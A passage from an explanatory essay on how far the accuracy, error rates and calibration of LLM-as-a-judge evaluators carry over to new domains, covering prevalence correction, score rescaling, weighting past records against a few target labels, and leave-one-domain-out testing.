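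The two earlier trained judges beat Llama 3.3 70B by 6 points on RewardBench, but by no more than 3 points on any other benchmark. Anyone choosing a judge by RewardBench alone would have expected a much larger gain than they got on the other benchmarks. Tan and colleagues suggest this is partly because developers commonly train reward models on data that also appears in RewardBench's reasoning section.

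The benefit of training can also depend on the subject. In mathematics, Skywork's 8B and 70B judges scored 29 and 13 points higher on the original JudgeBench pairs than the general Llama 3.1 models they were built from. In coding, the smaller judge scored the same as its base model and the larger one scored 5 points lower. The judges and the general models used different prompts, and there were only 42 coding pairs, but a gain as large as those in mathematics would have been hard to miss.

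Training a model to judge can introduce a new weakness. In Xu and colleagues' tests with supplied documents, Skywork's 70B judge chose a justified refusal over an invented answer in 11% of pairs, compared with 48% for the general Llama 3.1 70B. When the document contained the answer, the Skywork judge scored 82% and the general model 60%. The researchers suspect that training makes judges favour substantive answers, which helps on most benchmarks but is harmful when no answer exists. Another trained judge, Prometheus-2, was 20 to 30 points less aligned than the six general judges on the tool-calling tasks.

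Trained judges tend to be more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that training a 3B model as a judge cut a measure of instability from 0.530 to 0.245. However, consistency does not guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar work.

JudgePanel is more encouraging. Qian and colleagues had several models discuss pairs of chatbot responses, then trained a 14B model on about 8,500 discussions that reached the correct verdict. They report no overlap between these discussions and the four benchmarks. Training raised the model's accuracy by 5 points on RewardBench and 15 on RM-Bench, so the improvement extended well beyond the chatbot conversations used for training. However, the general models in the comparison were fairly old, and a strong general model from 2026 may do as well or better without special training.

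Unreliable labels probably lower the scores on PPE, where no judge in the table reached 50%. A panel of much larger models, with 260 billion parameters in total, scored 46.3%, less than a point above JudgePanel. Since such different judges scored nearly the same, disagreement among the people who supplied the preferences is a likely cause of the low scores.

The researchers then trained JudgePanel further for each benchmark, using 200 to 500 labelled cases from related datasets. Its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on JudgeBench and by 1 to 2.5 points on the others. An organisation that can label a few hundred cases from its own domain could try the same, but it would need to keep some of them out of the training to measure whether the judge has improved.

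## Moving cut-offs, confidence scores and accuracy estimates to a new domain

Most organisations can't label hundreds of cases every time they use a judge on a new task, so they usually reuse numbers they already have, such as the judge's error rates, the score above which it accepts an answer, or its overall accuracy. Each can fail in a different way on the new task.

### Correcting a pass rate

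Suppose a judge passes 40% of a large batch of answers. The true share of correct answers may be higher or lower, because the judge rejects some correct answers and passes some wrong ones. Here sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the expected pass rate is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

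Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, a pass rate of 40% implies that (0.40 − 0.10)/0.80 = 37.5% of the answers are correct. In the safety example from the first section, the same formula recovers the true count of 83 from judge A's 196 flagged responses.

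Suppose the judge is more lenient in the new domain and its actual specificity there is 0.75. The same 40% pass rate then implies that only 0.15/0.65 = 23% of the answers are correct. Using the old error rates would overestimate that share by 14 percentage points.

A confidence interval does not reveal this problem. Lee and colleagues' interval accounts for sampling error in both the new batch and the known-answer set, but it is valid only if the error rates have stayed the same. If the known-answer set had 100 correct and 100 wrong answers and the new batch was very large, the interval around 37.5% would run from roughly 32% to 43%, far above the true figure of 23%.

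The correction does work when the mix of cases changes. Lee and colleagues simulated a target domain in which half the answers were correct, and varied the share of correct answers in the known-answer set from 25% to 75%. The corrected estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while three other ways of using the known answers did not. The correction would therefore work for the strict evaluator in the first section, whose accuracy fell from 88% to 74% only because the work got better, but it would be unreliable for a judge whose severity or discrimination changes.

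Researchers often have to assume that an evaluator's error rates will stay the same on new data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, states this assumption openly. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of review items as similar or not, and the researchers used its error rates on 164 pairs with known answers to correct the share it called similar. On those 164 pairs, sensitivity was 0.871 and specificity was 0.968. The specificity estimate is based on three errors in 94 pairs, and a small change in it matters a great deal if similar pairs are rare. For example, if the model had called 6% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 3.3% with a specificity of 0.968 but 1.2% with a specificity of 0.95.

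Researchers can measure a judge's error rates again in the target domain, but they could instead use the labels this requires to estimate the share of correct answers directly. Lee and colleagues compare the precision of the two approaches for the same number of labels. When half the answers are correct and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 for the judge's corrected estimate to be more precise, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena's human preferences was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

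### When the error rates depend on whose work it is

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge with no discrimination and 1 for a perfect judge. The correction divides any mistake in the assumed error rates by J, so the same mistake causes a larger error when the judge is weak. In the example above, J was 0.8 and a 15-point mistake in specificity produced a 14-point error. With a J of 0.3, it would produce an error of about 38 points.

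*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. The table converts Fiedler's J values to balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Subject | Judge | Grading Gemma 3 12B | Grading Qwen 2.5 7B |
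|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 70% | 76% |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 84% |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 55% | 69% |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 59% | 76% |

Both judges graded biology answers less accurately, and they were much worse at grading one model than the other there. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, the apparent gap grew to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49), which made the wrong ranking more convincing.

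Estimating separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to reduce sampling error. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 15 points. PPI++ is less affected by a weak judge because it gives that judge little weight.

Checking whether two models' error rates differ detectably can rule out sharing those rates but can't justify it, particularly when the models are close in accuracy. In mathematics, Fiedler found no statistically significant difference in J between the two models, and their accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a lead of 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

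### Why ranking can survive when confidence fails

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and users accept every answer above some cut-off. In a new domain, a smaller share of the accepted answers may be correct even if the judge's error rates at that cut-off stay the same. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, 90% of accepted answers are correct when half of all answers are correct. If only 20% of the answers in the new domain are correct, that share falls to 69%. A user who needs 90% would have to raise the cut-off, but can't tell how far without knowing how scores relate to correctness in the new domain.

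Afrin and Shihab study that relationship for judges that report the probability that an answer is right. Such probabilities are often overconfident, so developers rescale them using known answers. The two simplest methods work on the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), of a score s:

one parameter (temperature scaling): new log-odds = old log-odds / T

two parameters (Platt scaling): new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

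With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. The one-parameter method can only move scores towards 0.5 or away from it. In the two-parameter method, b can also move every score up or down, so the average score can match the share of correct answers in the source domain.

Neither method changes the order of the answers if T and a are positive, so the judge ranks them as well as it did before, however accurate its new probabilities are.

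Afrin and Shihab prove that the difference in the share of correct answers between two domains can't show whether moving a judge to the new domain will cause problems. They call this difference the accuracy gap, though it concerns the accuracy of the answers, not of the judge. Their proof uses a judge that gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75. Targets A and B below come from that proof, and target C is a milder case in which the ranking still holds.

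| | Source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among answers scored 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 45% |
| Correct among answers scored 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| Correct overall | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average calibration error | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points | 20 points |

The accuracy gap is zero for all three targets, and the judge's scores have the same distribution in each. But its probabilities are perfect in A, the reverse of the truth in B, and badly wrong in C.

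A large gap between the shares of correct answers in the source and target is a warning only if the judge's average score doesn't change by a similar amount. Suppose 80% of source answers are correct and the judge's average score on them is 0.8, but only 50% of target answers are correct. If the average score falls only to 0.7 on the target, the calibration error there must be at least 20 points. If it falls to 0.5, the gap is no reason to expect calibration error.

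A second proof shows that no general method can work without target labels. If a judge gives every target answer the same score and nothing else distinguishes the answers, the unlabelled data look the same whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. Any method must therefore report the same probability in both cases, and even the safest choice, 50%, is wrong by 25 points. To do better, a method needs either some target labels or an assumption that rules out one of the cases.

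### Afrin and Shihab's 1,176 transfers

The experiments cover 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics problems, reading comprehension, summaries of dialogues and computer code. A small language model answered 40 questions in each domain. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and gave a probability that the model's answer was right. A transfer consists of one judge, one source domain and a different target domain. The eight main judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, account for 448 transfers, four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters for another 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for another 56. The researchers then repeated the main 448 with answers from a different small model.

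For each transfer, they fitted a rescaling of the judge's scores on 24 source cases, or on 16 labelled target cases, and tested it on 24 other target cases. They measured the result with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The table gives results for the main 448 transfers. The last column shows the share of transfers in which rescaling made the Brier score worse.

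| Method | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 24 source cases | −0.147 | 13% |
| One parameter | 16 target cases | −0.171 | 9% |
| Two parameters | 24 source cases | −0.052 | 34% |
| Two parameters | 16 target cases | −0.136 | 12% |

The 9% and 34% rates that Afrin and Shihab emphasise come from different methods as well as different labels, which weakens their conclusion that a few target labels are more useful than a map fitted elsewhere. With source labels alone, the one-parameter method harmed only 13% of transfers, so most of the improvement from 34% to 9% could come from using a simpler map. Target labels mattered much more for the two-parameter method. The rates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0% to 24% for the best method and 18% to 48% for the worst.

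The simpler map probably transferred better because it had fewer parameters to fit to the source. Two-parameter scaling can build in the source's share of correct answers, which may be very different from the target's. In about a fifth of the source fits, two-parameter scaling gave every answer almost the same probability, whatever the judge's score.

The judges' original probabilities were also so poor that almost any method of moving them toward 0.5 would help. Their average Brier score was 0.414, whereas a judge that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The best method lowered the average to about 0.243. It removed much of the false confidence, but the resulting probabilities were hardly more informative than answering 0.5 every time.

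A borrowed correction can do more harm to a better judge. For the four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose average Brier score was 0.299, the two-parameter map fitted on the source harmed 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a better score of 0.232. The source map worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while the same method fitted on 16 target labels improved it by 0.052 and harmed no transfers. This is only one judge, and an old one by late 2026, but the result is a reason not to assume that a borrowed correction is better than none.

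The accuracy gap only weakly predicted which transfers would go wrong. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under two-parameter scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) for the first set of answers and 0.09 for answers from the second model. A less careful analysis, in which the gap and the outcome shared labels, would have given 0.44 for the first set. The judge's original Brier score on the 16 labelled target cases was a better predictor in both sets, but anyone who has those labels can use them to rescale the scores directly.

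Afrin and Shihab also built a test that rejects a borrowed map when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. The test rarely raised false alarms, but even with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the maps that failed. A team with few labels would do better to use them for rescaling.

Better probabilities don't guarantee better decisions either. The researchers tested a fixed rule that accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.5. Under this rule, two-parameter scaling fitted on all the other domains cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision cost from 0.507 to 0.728 on the study's scale. Anyone who rescales a judge's scores should therefore choose the cut-off again.

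Each transfer was tested on only 24 cases, so a single result is weak evidence, and the 448 transfers are not independent because they reuse the same eight judges and eight domains. The overall pattern is more dependable than the individual figures. Across ten different splits of the cases, the harm rate of one-parameter scaling on target labels never exceeded 16%. It is unknown whether the rate would be as low for the strongest current judges.

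### Combining a past record with a few target cases

Sixteen cases are too few to measure an evaluator's accuracy in the target domain, but its record elsewhere is also informative. The sensible estimate is a weighted average of the two. If τ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's true accuracy between domains and v is the sampling variance of its target score, then

estimate = w × target score + (1 − w) × past average, where w = τ² / (τ² + v)

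Suppose an evaluator has averaged 85% accuracy in past domains, with a between-domain standard deviation of 8 points, so τ² is 0.0064. It then gets 11 of 16 target cases right, or 69%. For an accuracy near 80%, v is about 0.16/16 = 0.01, so the weight on the target score is 0.39 and the estimate is 79%. The table compares this estimate with those from larger target samples in which the evaluator also scores about 69%.

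| Target cases | Correct | Weight on target score | Estimated accuracy | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 85% | 69% to 100% |
| 16 | 11 | 0.39 | 79% | 66% to 91% |
| 100 | 69 | 0.80 | 72% | 65% to 79% |
| 400 | 276 | 0.94 | 70% | 66% to 74% |

In this example, the whole past record gets the same weight as about 25 target cases, the number at which v equals τ². Adding more cases from the same past domains would not increase that weight, because the uncertainty comes from how much domains differ.

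The result depends heavily on τ, which is hard to estimate. With only five past domains, an observed standard deviation of 8 points is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 5 to 23. The observed spread also includes sampling error, which has to be removed before estimating τ. If each past score came from 100 cases, a true spread of 8 points would appear as about 9. The spread can also be larger than 8. In the 21-judge study, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points across the three benchmarks. With τ at 12 instead of 8, the estimate based on 11 correct answers out of 16 falls from 79% to 75%.

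The calculation also assumes that the new domain is drawn from the same collection as the old ones. For a judge moving from English essays to tool use by agents, it would be safer to increase τ, which gives the past record less weight, than to rely on a spread measured across similar domains.

### Reputation across types of online work

In online labour markets, an employer may have to decide how much weight to give a freelancer's excellent web design ratings when the freelancer applies for a translation job. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, analysed more than a million completed tasks on the platform oDesk. Their models estimate each worker's quality separately for each category of work, using the worker's own ratings and those of people with similar histories. The models predicted workers' future performance up to 25% more accurately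 than ordinary feedback scores did. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis recommend that platforms display different reputation scores for different jobs.

The best improvement gives an optimistic picture of the results, and a relative gain can be large when the starting point is poor, as it was in Kokkodis's *Dynamic, Multi-dimensional, and Skillset-specific Reputation Systems for Online Work*. Across 58,459 tasks, a worker's current overall reputation explained 1.0% of the variance in performance on the next task, while a new score specific to the skills the task required explained 3.2%. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.10 and 0.18.

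Part of that gain comes from allowing for changes in a worker's quality over time, rather than from matching skills. In a more direct comparison, dividing skills into ten dimensions instead of one improved the ranking of workers by about 17%. This supports the idea that reputation is partly specific to the type of work, but even a matched reputation predicted very little. One reason is that employers give nearly everybody high ratings, so scores seldom separate good workers from mediocre ones. The median worker had also completed only five tasks.

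These findings are only indirect evidence about evaluators, because freelancers' ratings measure employers' satisfaction with their work, not agreement with known answers. They are more useful as a warning to anyone building a reputation system for evaluators, since a single overall score based on generous feedback could be almost useless for choosing between evaluators.

### Testing on a domain left out

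An organisation with known answers in several domains can test how well its methods transfer before relying on them. It hides one domain's answers, uses the other domains to choose evaluators and fit every correction, and then checks the results against the hidden answers. It repeats this for each domain. The usual alternative, a random split of all the cases, only tests new cases from familiar domains and can make a method look more general than it is.

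Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, ran both kinds of test on Jury-on-Demand, a system that picks a different panel of model judges for each case. For each of ten judges, a statistical model predicts whether the judge's score will match a human's, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic. The system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability.

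Some of these patterns may hold in many domains. For example, the judges were worse at checking long answers than short ones against source documents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the other judges on short answers but often gave full marks to long answers with unsupported content, so the system learned to avoid using it for long answers.

In the random-split test on that task, Jury-on-Demand's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human scores, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means no relationship. Averaging all ten judges gave 0.58, and the best single judge had 0.63. The harder test, on two other tasks, left out one data source at a time. The first three rows below cover the relevance of answers based on retrieved documents, and the other four cover whether summaries stick to their source. The "best elsewhere" column uses the judge with the highest average tau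 on the task's other sources, calculated from the published results.

| Source left out | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Judge that was best elsewhere | Best judge in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 or 0.58 (tie) | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
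| TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Jury-on-Demand beat the fixed jury on six of the seven sources. It did worse on SummEval (0.63 against 0.68), so what it had learned about the judges from the other three sources was misleading there. Li and colleagues call the generalisation partial and expect more varied training data to improve it.

Someone who chose a single judge for TL;DR by its results on the other three summary sources would have picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored only 0.32, well below the fixed jury. Averaged over all seven sources, choosing the judge that did best on the others worked about as well as the fixed jury (both about 0.58 or 0.59), while Jury-on-Demand scored 0.63. Using several judges seems to protect against the worst choices, even if it seldom beats the best judge by much.

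These are single results without error margins, and some of the differences are small. All seven tests changed only the source of the material. The task, criterion and scoring scale stayed the same, so the tests don't show how a jury trained on summaries would perform on another task. Testing that would require leaving whole tasks out of training.

Li and colleagues also tried to correct each judge's tendency to score higher or lower than people. They used human ratings from each dataset to adjust the scores in that dataset, then rebuilt the jury. The jury's tau rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task but fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on another. On one set of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tau fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because the adjustment turned many of its 5s into 4s. Unlike the scaling methods above, this method can damage a judge's ranking, because it can give the same new score to cases that originally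 had different scores.

Leaving out domains also measures how wrong a carried-over accuracy figure is likely to be. The spread of the prediction errors includes the differences between domains and the uncertainty in the past average. With eight past domains and a τ of 8 points, for example, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, not counting sampling error in the domain left out. An organisation can use this spread to attach a realistic margin to the figure it carries into the next domain.

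### When the target domain has no known answers

Sometimes nobody can supply target labels because the work is too new or too expensive to check. Afrin and Shihab's proof rules out a general solution, but some methods work under particular assumptions. One gives more weight to the source cases that most resemble the target. It is valid if similar inputs have the same chance of being correct in both domains and if the source contains cases like those in the target. In an artificial test that met these conditions, reweighting cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

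Reweighting had no effect on the real domains. A simple program could nearly always tell source questions from target questions by their wording, so there were no similar cases to give more weight to. An organisation can run this check before trusting any reweighting, because it needs no target answers. Another method, which assumes that only the share of correct answers has changed, also worked in an artificial test but harmed 49% of the real transfers.

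Unlabelled cases can also prove that old error rates are wrong. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, it should pass between 10% and 90% of any large batch, whatever share of the answers is correct. A pass rate of 4% would make the correction return a negative share of correct answers, which is impossible, so at least one of the rates must have changed. A pass rate within the limits does not confirm the old rates. In the opening example, the pass rate was 40% even though the specificity had fallen to 0.75.

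Disagreement puts an upper limit on accuracy, although high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If a judge changes its verdict on 20% of pairs when the two responses swap places, its average accuracy over both orders can't exceed 90%, assuming one response in each pair really is better. Likewise, if two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 30% of cases, their average accuracy can't exceed 85%.

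Planting errors in target work that experts believe to be sound may also provide some known answers. The share of planted errors that the judge catches directly measures its ability to find errors of that kind in that material. This share probably overstates how well the judge finds natural errors, which tend to be less obvious, and it doesn't measure how often the judge objects to good work.

Beyond this, the most anyone can give is a range, stated with its assumptions. Suppose a judge passes 40% of the target answers, and experience in other domains suggests that its sensitivity and specificity each lie between 0.75 and 0.95. The true share of correct answers is then between 21% and 50%. If the organisation would make the same decision at both ends of that range, it can go ahead without labels, provided it is willing to defend the assumption that the judge's sensitivity and specificity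 in the new domain fall within the range seen in the old ones.
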